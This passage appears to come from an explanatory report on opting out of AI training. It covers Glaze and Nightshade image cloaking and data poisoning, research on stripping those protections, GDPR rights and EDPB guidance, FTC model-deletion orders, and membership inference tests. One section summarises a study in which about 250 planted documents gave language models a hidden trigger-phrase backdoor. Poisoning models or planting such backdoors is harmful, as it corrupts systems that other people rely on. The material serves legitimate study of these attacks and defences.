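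For the working artists, raters judged the protection successful 94.3% of the time when Stable Diffusion had trained on cloaked pictures, compared with 4.6% when it had trained on the originals. The figure was still 87.2% when only a quarter of the pictures were cloaked. It stayed above 85% when the researchers tried to defeat the cloaks by adding noise, compressing the pictures or training the model to resist them. More than 92% of the artists said they would post pictures cloaked at the strength used in these tests (p = 0.05), and almost a third would accept a cloak four times as strong, which is plainly visible.

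Under these ratings, Glaze succeeds if an imitation is ugly, even if it matches the artist's style. That is reasonable for an artist worried about losing commissions, but a more skilled mimic would lower Glaze's score by getting better pictures out of the same cloaked art.

Glaze also covers only some of the uses the photographer may want to refuse. It is meant to protect against fine-tuning on an individual's work, and according to the Glaze website, it has little or no effect on styles that a large model has already learned. A developer training a general model on billions of pictures can still use a cloaked portrait to teach it what a violin looks like.

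### How Nightshade poisons a concept

Nightshade, which the Chicago group presented at a security conference in 2024, uses almost the same calculation as Glaze with a different target. To poison the concept "dog", the software generates a picture of an unrelated subject, such as a cat, and changes a photograph of a dog until its features approach those of the cat picture. In the formula for Glaze, the features of the cat picture replace Φ(Ω(x, T)). People still see a dog, and the photograph keeps its "dog" caption. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs.

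*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains that a training set may contain billions of pictures but relatively few of any one concept. The effect of poisoned dog pictures therefore depends more on their share of the pictures labelled "dog" than on their share of the whole dataset. The Chicago group found that about 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a prompt in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The group did this by training an existing SDXL model further, which is easier to disrupt than training from scratch with every clean picture included.

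The damage also spreads to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" affects "puppy" and "wolf", and poisoning "fantasy art" affects "dragon" and the name of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan. After the group poisoned 250 different prompts in one SDXL model, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures in general.

| | Glaze | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| The picture's features move toward | The same picture in another style | A picture of an unrelated concept |
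| Intended result | Imitations of the artist come out in the wrong style | The model draws the wrong thing for an ordinary word |
| Who is affected | Whoever tries to imitate the artist | Everyone who uses the model |
| Can one artist do it alone? | Yes, by cloaking enough of their own work | Only if a developer collects enough poisoned pictures of the same concept |

Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed training expensive enough that developers prefer to buy licences. It does not hide the style of the artist who uses it, so it can help the photographer only indirectly, and only if many other people use it too.

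### Tests by other researchers

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and a similar tool called Mist. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures. They did this once without trying to defeat the protection and once with each of four methods for weakening it. They then generated pictures from ten prompts for each artist, and five crowd workers compared each picture with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work.

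The success rate is the share of those 50 votes that went to the imitation made from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero means it worked almost every time.

Glaze did worse than its makers had reported even when nobody tried to defeat it. The imitations won 30% of the votes, whereas Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original results implied 10% at most. They used a standard fine-tuning program with slightly different settings from the Chicago group's, and this alone seems to have weakened the cloaks. The best of the four methods had a median success rate above 40% against all three tools, and it relied on image-processing software that was already available when the tools came out.

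Hönig and colleagues also let the mimic choose the best of the four results for each prompt. The chosen images beat imitations made from unprotected art, but the comparison favors the mimic, who gets four attempts against one. The crowd workers were not artists, and most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that could expose weaknesses in the tools. But ordinary customers' opinions may matter more than other artists' when it comes to lost commissions.

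The Glaze team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 with stronger protection against it. The team objected that the attack destroys part of the artwork along with the cloak, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast pictures. The cloak is easier to remove from flat, smooth styles such as cartoons. The team made its first examples with its own imitation of the attack, and later acknowledged that the attackers' code produced better pictures.

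Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had made a similar objection to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, they tested the method's code and reported several limitations, including a weak effect on artists who were not already famous. Hönig and colleagues' best method did not have that limitation, with a success rate of 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

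Protection varied widely between artists, and none of the tools lets artists check how well it works for them. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) proposes predicting how well a given picture will be protected and tailoring the cloak to it.

### Detecting and removing the changes

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a network trained to recognise the changes that Glaze and Nightshade make, rather than general image processing. Anyone can run these tools on their own pictures, so the researchers made many pairs of clean and protected images to train the network. LightShed first decides whether a picture has been protected, then estimates the change and removes it.

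Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures poisoned with Nightshade and did not wrongly flag any clean ones. They also report that it removed the poison effectively, but a high detection rate doesn't show how closely a cleaned picture matches the original. They found that one trained network could recognise several kinds of protection, including Glaze. Two years earlier, Shan and colleagues had tested a general-purpose detector on Glaze, and it caught fewer than 53% of the cloaked pictures.

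The Chicago group keeps Glaze's code private to make attacks harder. Keeping it private did not stop LightShed, which needed only examples of the tools' output. The group can't keep those examples from attackers, because it gives the program to any artist who wants it.

According to Martin and colleagues, the changes are so easy to find because both tools add regular patterns that follow the shapes in the picture, and a network can learn these patterns in a way it can't learn random noise. Applying one tool after the other made the patterns easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for extra safety may help the filter. The researchers told Fast Company Middle East, in *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, that more random changes would be harder to recognise but could spoil the picture for human viewers. They said they had warned the tools' makers about the weaknesses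 before publicising them, and they share LightShed's code only for research.

A developer that detects a protected picture could also leave it out of the training set, as the artist wanted. The cloak would then signal the artist's preference even after a website strips the picture's metadata. But the artist can't tell whether a developer has discarded the picture or removed the cloak, and a cloak is a poor substitute for the express reservation that EU copyright law requires.

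Removing protection no longer takes a special tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used five ordinary image models, including FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o, against six protection schemes. They succeeded in all eight case studies, and larger, more advanced models did better. They tested style protection on Mist, so their results don't directly measure the Chicago tools, Glaze and Nightshade. In the Mist test, people preferred their results to LightShed's. The researchers also built protections designed to resist the attack, and the same models removed those too.

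Newer protections may transfer better between models. *VOID* (2026) computes its changes on an old version of Stable Diffusion and tests them on other generators, including two recent FLUX models. Earlier protections weakened considerably on models they were not built for, while VOID still produced strong colour shifts and distorted content on FLUX. Its FLUX scores come from automated measures, which Hönig and colleagues consider unreliable for judging whether someone has copied a style. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) presents an attack on such protections, designed for cases where the protector and the attacker use different models.

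Researchers have also extended the idea to video, audio and handwriting. *InkShield* (2026) protects handwriting from programs that imitate it. A cloak covering the whole page would be visible on the blank paper, so InkShield changes only the edges of the strokes. Text on a web page is harder to protect this way because a reader would notice a changed word.

### Why a published cloak can't be repaired

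Suppose the photographer cloaks a new portrait in 2027 with the latest version of Glaze, and a scraper downloads it the same week. In 2029 someone releases a filter that removes that version's cloak. The photographer can put a better-protected file on his website, but the scraper can apply the new filter to the copy it already has. The cloak protects a scraped copy only until someone finds a way to defeat it.

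Cloaking the violinist's portrait now would not protect the copies already online. Shan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for established artists, because a mimic can learn their styles from older, uncloaked work.

The Glaze team and its critics agree on these facts but draw different conclusions. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak tool will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team answers that antivirus programs and spam filters are also imperfect, that artists suffer harm every day, and that they can cloak their pictures again when a new version comes out. Shawn Shan, one of Glaze's creators, similarly compared the tools to firewalls in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, while calling the tools "far from future-proof".

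The comparison with antivirus software holds for a mimic who gives up at the first difficulty, but not for a patient one. An antivirus company can update the computer it protects, but the Glaze team cannot update a copy of an image on someone else's disk. The tools might also give artists false confidence, although one artist who uses Glaze, Renato Roldan, told ABC News that he still hesitates to post as much as he used to.

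### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a result that seemed to favour poisoning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. They planted documents in the training data to teach each model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a certain phrase in the prompt. In the main experiment, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. About 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor at every model size, even though they made up a far smaller share of the larger datasets.

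The experiment doesn't show that 250 artists could damage any image generator, mainly because its poison had no clean examples to compete with. The trigger was a phrase that ordinary documents do not contain. Nightshade tries to change the meaning of a word, such as "dog", that the training data already illustrates. If a developer doubles its dataset, it will probably double the number of clean images of dogs as well, and artists may need more poisoned ones to have the same effect.

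The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data. An artist's poisoned picture gets in only if a crawler collects it, the curator's filters keep it, and nobody catches it with a detector such as LightShed. A filter that catches 99.98% of poisoned pictures would miss about one in 5,000, so around 500,000 would have to reach the filter for 100 to get through.

A backdoor would not serve the artists' purpose very well either. The model still works normally for everyone who doesn't use the trigger, so a developer has little reason to buy licences. The backdoor also doesn't keep anyone's work out of the model.

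Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in models that connect pictures with text. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisoned the captions in training data for CLIP, the kind of model behind LAION's filter. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off, at 35 per target picture in one type of attack. But the attackers wrote captions to link chosen pictures with the wrong text, whereas artists who use Nightshade change the pixels, leave the captions alone and want to affect a whole concept.

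### Self-help as enforcement

Cloaking gives artists some protection against imitation without the cooperation of a developer, a website or a court. It can spoil the results for a mimic who downloads twenty pictures, runs a standard program and does nothing else. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the experiments test what mimics can do rather than how much effort most of them make. Evidence since 2024 gives artists little reason to rely on a cloak against someone willing to look for a removal tool.

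The burden also falls more heavily on artists. Each artist has to process every picture and accept some visible damage, which is worst on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, while a developer can build one filter and run it on everything. For a large company, that may cost less than negotiating with the artists.

Nightshade can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. If the photographer poisons a picture, a developer that obeys the robots.txt file on the photographer's site may still collect the newspaper's copy. A university may also collect it for research, which the photographer can't refuse under EU law. Users of the resulting model did not choose its training data. Neither did the artist Michael Whelan, but his name can stop working as a prompt because other people poisoned "fantasy art".

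Defenders of poisoning can reply that a developer can avoid these problems by using licensed pictures or discarding any that a detector flags. Detection is now accurate enough to make the second option realistic, but this also weakens Nightshade as a deterrent, because a developer that wants to ignore artists' refusals can use the same detector to find the pictures it needs to clean. Machine unlearning may not fully remove the effect of any poisoned pictures the developer misses.

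Cloaking is easier to defend than poisoning because the artist changes only their own picture, and nobody is entitled to a free copy that is easy to imitate. One objection is that Glaze obstructs imitation that the law may allow, since copyright does not cover styles. But Glaze doesn't stop a human painter from learning the style by looking, and anyone training a model to imitate it still has to copy the artist's pictures, which copyright can cover.

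The law does little to stop people from removing a cloak. Anyone can open and view a cloaked picture, so a US court that follows the reasoning in the Ziff Davis case would probably find that the cloak does not control access and that the ban on circumventing access controls does not apply. A separate rule covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as copy protection. But a cloak does not prevent copying, and the rule bans only the trade in tools that defeat such measures, not defeating them.

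Poisoning might expose the artist to a legal claim. US computer crime law forbids knowingly transmitting code or information to damage someone's computer without authorisation, and British law forbids unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer or its data. An artist who posts a poisoned picture on their own website can argue that they sent it to nobody and that the developer chose to take it. That defence is weaker for someone who uploads thousands of poisoned pictures to a shared dataset to break models. It would hardly help a photographer who sold a developer a licence and then delivered poisoned files, since the developer would have a claim for breach of contract. A photographer who cloaks or poisons published work therefore has to keep clean originals for paying clients and developers.

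## Withdrawing personal data under data protection law

The violinist has a claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers a picture that identifies her no matter who took it. It lets her withdraw consent, object to a use and demand erasure. These rights matter because she has no copyright in her portrait to reserve and can't cloak the four copies already online. She sends her requests to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use her data. If one organisation builds a dataset and a developer later trains on it, each is normally the controller for its own part, so she has to write to both.

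### Consent, objection and erasure

Suppose the violinist agreed to let a start-up train an image generator on her rehearsal photographs. Article 7(3) lets her withdraw that consent at any time, and the start-up must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. If she withdraws, the start-up must stop training on the photographs and delete them, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Any training it did before she withdrew remains lawful. Whether it may keep using the resulting model depends on whether the model still contains her data, because storing personal data also needs a legal ground.

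Few developers ask for consent in the first place. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains why in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A company that scrapes the web has no relationship with the people in its data and usually can't identify them all, let alone ask them. The draft adds that neither a public post nor the absence of a robots.txt file amounts to consent to scraping.

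Developers mostly rely on legitimate interests instead, under Article 6(1)(f). This ground has three conditions:

- The developer has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a conversational assistant.
- It needs the personal data for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would work equally well.
- The person's interests and rights do not outweigh the developer's interest.

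The developer carries out this assessment itself, and no authority has to approve it before training starts.

Because the violinist never consented to the scraping, she has no consent to withdraw, and her usual remedy is an objection under Article 21. She has to give reasons that relate to her particular situation, such as fake pictures of her in circulation. A general dislike of AI might not be enough. The developer must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. By contrast, someone who objects to direct marketing doesn't have to give a reason, and the company must stop using their data for that purpose.

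In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB suggests that developers go beyond Article 21 by offering an unconditional opt-out. It also suggests a pause between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people have time to object. These steps are normally voluntary, but they may help developers meet the third condition. The pause matters because a developer has a month to answer a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. The violinist can demand that the developer set her data aside in the meantime, but only if she knows the developer has it.

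Under Article 17, a person can have their data erased if they successfully object to its use, if they withdraw consent and no other legal ground applies, or if the data was used unlawfully. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so the newspaper could probably keep the portrait beside its concert review even if a developer had to delete its copy.

A developer has to find the portrait before deleting it. Searching for the violinist's name would find the copies whose alt-text includes it. Finding the others might require running face recognition on everyone in the dataset, which would be a new intrusion on all of them. Under the GDPR, a developer that can't identify someone doesn't have to comply with that person's erasure request until they supply more information. The exemption doesn't list objections, but they pose the same practical difficulty.

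### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If the violinist succeeds, the developer can delete the picture from its training set. Whether it must also change a model already trained on the picture depends on whether the model's parameters are personal data. The Irish data protection authority put this question to the EDPB in September 2024, noting that the national authorities had no common position.

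The EDPB answered that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They may treat it as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used in training, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. A published model therefore needs stricter testing than one that only a company's employees can access. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If an authority can't confirm from the developer's documents that the model is anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

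Large general-purpose models are unlikely to pass the EDPB's test for anonymity. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports near-copies that took 175 million generated pictures to find, and a developer could argue that nobody is reasonably likely to go to such trouble. But Stable Diffusion also produced a recognisable Barack Obama on request, and any chatbot that can give a politician's date of birth has the same problem. The picture of Obama was not a copy, but the EDPB's reasoning also covers information that a model infers about a person, accurately or not.

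Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper of July 2024. The commissioner argued that a language model contains no information about a particular person, because it splits text into fragments and stores statistical relations between them. On this view, storing a model is not a use of personal data, and people's rights apply only to an AI system's inputs and outputs. The commissioner considered attacks that extract training data generally too laborious to change this conclusion.

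The Hamburg argument is persuasive for the great majority of training examples, which leave only a diffuse influence on the parameters, but weak for memorised ones. A compressed photograph of a face is also a string of numbers that looks nothing like a face, yet it is personal data because ordinary software can turn it back into a picture. The EDPB makes a similar point about encoded information. An awkward result of the EDPB's own test is that a model can fail it because of what it retains about Obama, even if nothing about the violinist is recoverable. The GDPR then applies to the model, but the model contains none of her data to erase.

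| | If the model retains her data | On the Hamburg view |
|---|---|---|
| The portrait in the training set | Her right to erasure applies | Her right to erasure applies |
| The model's parameters | Her right to erasure applies | She has no claim |
| Generated pictures that identify her | Her rights apply | Her rights apply |
| If the training was unlawful | Later use of the model may be unlawful too | Later use of the model is unaffected |

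The last row also matters to companies that use other developers' models. If a model retains personal data, the EDPB expects a company that deploys it to check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB agrees with Hamburg that unlawful training doesn't affect its later use. This gives developers a reason to prevent memorisation, but it also means that a developer could train an anonymous model unlawfully and then operate it lawfully, unless an authority intervenes over the training.

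The opinion guides the national authorities but does not bind courts, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* warned that the authorities might continue to diverge because they do not always agree on what counts as anonymous. Where the right to erasure covers a model's parameters, the developer has to retrain the model or try machine unlearning.

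### The draft guidelines on scraping

The EDPB adopted Guidelines 03/2026 on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public comment. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* that a four-page summary followed in October. Comments closed on 30 October, and the text may still change.

The draft tells developers to exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit only humans. The 2024 opinion listed this as one of the extra precautions that could help a developer justify using the data. The draft places it under data minimisation, the principle that a controller may collect only the personal data it needs. If the final version keeps this change, a developer that ignores robots.txt will find it harder to argue that respecting the file was optional. Robots.txt, which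 a New York judge compared to a "keep off the grass" sign, would then carry some weight under EU data protection law, even for pages that contain no copyrighted work.

A site's refusal to allow scraping also affects the balance of interests, because people do not expect a developer to scrape a platform that forbids it. The draft gives the example of a user whose platform blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI training on users' data. In the opposite example, users can reasonably expect scraping because the platform is open to everyone and warns them about it. Neither example fits the violinist, who uploaded nothing. The newspaper decides what its robots.txt file contains, and if it welcomes crawlers, she may never learn of it. An opt-out list is the more useful suggestion for people in her position. They could use it to register the sites where their data appears, even before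 a developer collects it. But she would have to find those sites and each developer's list.

After training, the draft offers less. It acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, and treats this as a reason to give people's interests more weight before training begins. Its most detailed instructions concern special categories of data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies. The EDPB borrows a partial way out from a 2019 judgment on search engines, in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition within the limits of an operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer that picks up such data unintentionally may be able to rely on this if it does the following:

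1. It filters out such data, and sites likely to contain it, before collection.
2. It deletes what it finds in the dataset, including on a plausible request from the person concerned.
3. It tests the model's resistance to extraction and filters its output.
4. It monitors the output after release and acts at once if such data appears, for example by strengthening the filters.

The draft mentions unlearning only as something to consider "in the longer term". Unlearning algorithms might replace filters or retraining if they could one day guarantee deletion. Until then, if a model has memorised a patient's medical picture, the patient could get the file deleted and the output blocked, but the picture could still remain in the model's parameters.

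Lawyers for the companies that have to comply published much of the early commentary. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from a law firm's blog, praises the draft for recognizing that a developer may not know what it has collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but objects that the requirements don't always reflect this. The objection is partly right, since a developer can hardly delete data on request if it can't find it. It is weaker for special categories of data, where the duties in the draft depend on what a developer is able to do. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* considers the practical steps useful but the standard still high. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements* says the draft leaves questions open but offers important guidance to platform operators. People whose data is in a model could object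 that the draft is too lenient, because a duty to consider unlearning later has no deadline and gives developers little reason to hurry.

### Meta and the posts of its European users

Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts tested the right to object on a large scale. In 2024 the company told European users that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish authority, its main regulator in the EU. The Irish authority then asked the EDPB for an opinion, which was issued as Opinion 28/2024.

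In April 2025 Meta announced that on 27 May it would begin training on adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with its AI assistant, but not on private messages between friends. It notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form. Meta promised to honour every objection, including those from 2024, so in practice users did not need the particular reasons that Article 21 requires. However, they had to object before 27 May to keep all their existing posts out of the training, and someone who rarely opened Facebook could easily miss the notice.

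A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction to stop Meta's planned AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training was due to start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not achieve its aim equally well by less intrusive means. When weighing that interest against users' interests, the court counted in Meta's favour its steps to reduce the harm, such as removing direct identifiers from the training data, and users' ability to object or make their posts private. For sensitive data about third parties, the court relied on the same search-engine judgment that the EDPB later used to reason that the prohibition on processing such data takes effect when the person concerned asks for removal.

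The court examined the case only summarily, as is usual in urgent proceedings, so its ruling does not settle whether the training was lawful. But by the time a court reaches a final decision in a case like this, the models have already trained on the posts. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's application against the same training because the matter was not urgent.

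**People who objected late** could still use the form, but their objections applied only from then on. If a user objected in July 2025, Meta had to keep the user's posts out of later training, but a model that had trained on them in June kept what it had learned. The consumer organisation had warned users that they could not get such data back. Under the EDPB's test, the user might still demand erasure from the model if it had memorised a post, but the user would have to know about the memorisation, and the form did not provide a way to find out.

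**People in other users' posts** had even less control, because the form covered only the account of the person who filled it in. Meta warned in its privacy information that it might still use data about people who had objected, or who had no account, if someone else posted a picture of them or mentioned them in a caption. If an admirer shares the violinist's portrait publicly on Instagram, her objection doesn't cover the post. She can ask the admirer to object, delete the post or make it private. Meta has a separate form for people whose data comes from third parties, but an earlier version asked for a prompt and a screenshot showing the personal data in a model's answer. Anyone who has to provide this evidence can object only after the model has trained on the data and revealed it.

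The Cologne court treated the objection form as a reason to let the training proceed. That is fair to users who saw the notice in time, but the form works through accounts, so it does little for people who appear in users' pictures.

### Orders to delete models

An authority can go further than any individual and order a company to delete the model itself. US lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained from the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, first used the remedy against a developer of face recognition in 2021. The company, Everalbum, ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it misled users about face recognition, kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and used faces from customers' pictures to develop technology that it sold to other businesses. The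 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face data it had collected without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

Later settlements followed the same pattern:

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Its Kurbo app collected children's data without parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
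| Ring | 2023 | Employees watched customers' private videos, and the company trained algorithms on videos without consent | Certain videos and the models derived from them |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Its face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and the models built from them |

Deleting a model removes everything it learned from the data, so nobody has to work out which parameters to change. It also takes away what the company gained by breaking the law, which a fine may not do. However, the companies in these cases agreed to settle, and the models were narrow tools they could replace. Everalbum had already closed the Ever app and renamed itself Paravision by the time of its settlement, and said its latest face recognition model used no data from Ever's users. Individuals can complain to the FTC but can't compel it to seek this remedy.

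European authorities have similar powers. According to the EDPB, they can order a developer to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both, though retraining the model may be enough. The order must be proportionate, and authorities may consider the seriousness of the breach, the risks to people, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. This test favours the largest developers, because an order to delete a model is harder to justify the more the model cost to train and the more people depend on it.

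No authority is publicly known to have ordered the deletion of a large general-purpose model. Italy's authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in 2023. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million over ChatGPT and ordered an information campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision in court. Also in 2024, the Irish authority took X to court over the training of its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop training Grok on EU users' public posts from a period of about three months, and the authority ended the case without an order to delete Grok. These measures can prevent future use of data, but they leave existing models in place.

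### Plans to amend the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to cover AI training, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a new Article 88c that would have recognised developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, subject to a balancing test and an unconditional right to object.

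The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first rejected the article. Agence Europe reported their opposition in April 2026 in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that restores the idea as Article 88 bis, which would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many developers already rely on this ground and that the change would settle a legal dispute about it.

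Under the Council's text, the right to object would apply to all AI uses of personal data, whatever the legal ground, which is broader than the present rule. But the text refers to the existing Article 21, so it drops the unconditional right in the Commission's proposal. Meta chose to accept objections without asking for particular reasons, but the Council's text would let another company require them.

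Supporters and opponents disagree about how much else would change. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) welcomes the Commission's version because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European AI. CERRE is a think tank whose members include large technology companies, regulators and universities. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's version "digital expropriation", arguing it would presume that companies' interests override people's rights. noyb adds that the safeguards mentioned in that version would apply anyway. Cornelißen, by contrast, expects the balancing test to survive because the new article relies on Article 6(1)(f), which contains the test. If that is right, the change is smaller than noyb fears, but authorities would still find it harder to conclude that AI training fails the test.

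The Council would require a company to delete any sensitive data it finds that entered a training set unintentionally. If deletion is technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier draft, from May, that also excused companies from deletion that took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. Either rule would bring the law closer to what developers can do now by allowing suppression where the GDPR otherwise requires erasure. Either rule would be hard to apply to a published model, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters is a third party who already has the data.

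None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores members on privacy. Once the Parliament has a position, it must negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission. Until they agree on one, the violinist's rights remain those in the present GDPR.

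## How to tell whether data was used in training

Like Company asked a court to rule on Google's use of its articles, but there was no evidence that Google had trained on them. The violinist has the same difficulty when she asks a developer to erase her portrait. Unless the developer discloses its training data, an outsider has to infer from the finished model whether particular data was used.

### The basic test

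A membership inference test estimates whether a given example was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues presented an early version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They tested it on hospital discharge records, among other data, because a person's presence in such a dataset is itself private.

The simplest test uses the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and its loss on an article is high if it gave the article's actual tokens low probabilities. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss on an article suggests that the model was trained on it.

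But some text is easy to predict. A standard notice about tickets and opening times may have a low loss in a model that never trained on it, while an eccentric interview has a high loss even after training. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this with reference models. The tester trains some models on data that includes the article and others on data that leaves it out, records the loss of each on the article, and asks which group the suspect model resembles:

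Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the article) / p(ℓ | trained without it)

Here ℓ is the suspect model's loss, and each p is the height of a bell curve fitted to one group's losses. Suppose the losses average 2.8 with the article and 3.0 without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the suspect model's loss is 2.75, the ratio is about 20, which means that loss is about 20 times as likely with the article in the training data as without it.

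### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues tried the simple loss test on an image classifier and found that it was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test was mainly good at recognising images the model had not trained on. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates as most likely to be training images, it was right only 48% of the time.

An accuser needs to know the test's true-positive rate, the share of used works that it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of unused works that it flags by mistake. If the developer used few of the works tested, most of the flagged works can be false alarms even with a low false-positive rate.

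Suppose a picture agency tests 10,000 photographs, of which a developer used 2%, and the test catches 5% of used works at a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 10 of the 200 used photographs and 98 of the 9,800 unused ones. Only 10 of its 108 alarms, about 9%, are correct. The same test looks much better if the developer used more of the archive:

| Share of the 10,000 works used | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
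|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 83% |

The agency doesn't know which row applies, because the share of its archive that the developer used is part of what it wants to find out.

### What the tests achieve on language models

Several early tests on language models reached an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.8. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing gives 0.5. These tests could have scored well by recognising newer events or topics, because their training documents came from before the model's cutoff date and their unused documents from after it. Later researchers showed that simple classifiers could beat the best published tests on these datasets without consulting the model.

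Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, show how large this effect can be. They trained a small model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration. The AUC was above 0.95 when they compared these titles with ones from Trump's second term, but only about 0.6 when they compared them with other Biden titles.

Tests without this flaw do much worse. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run the likelihood-ratio test on models with up to a billion parameters. When the models trained on each document once, as is common, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made the test more effective, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a smaller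 model trained twice on half the data.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) gave the tester an even better reference. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and the order in which the model received it. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length, source and difficulty, randomly chose one from each pair, and repeated the last stage of training with the chosen documents swapped in. The reference was the released model, which was nearly identical but had not trained on those documents.

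In 85.4% of the pairs that the model saw only once, the chosen document gained more in likelihood than its partner. But the comparison with the twin identified only 3.8% of used documents at a 1% false-positive rate, because documents vary so much that most of these gains don't stand out. A refined score identified 8.8%, and tests with no reference model identified at most 1.6%.

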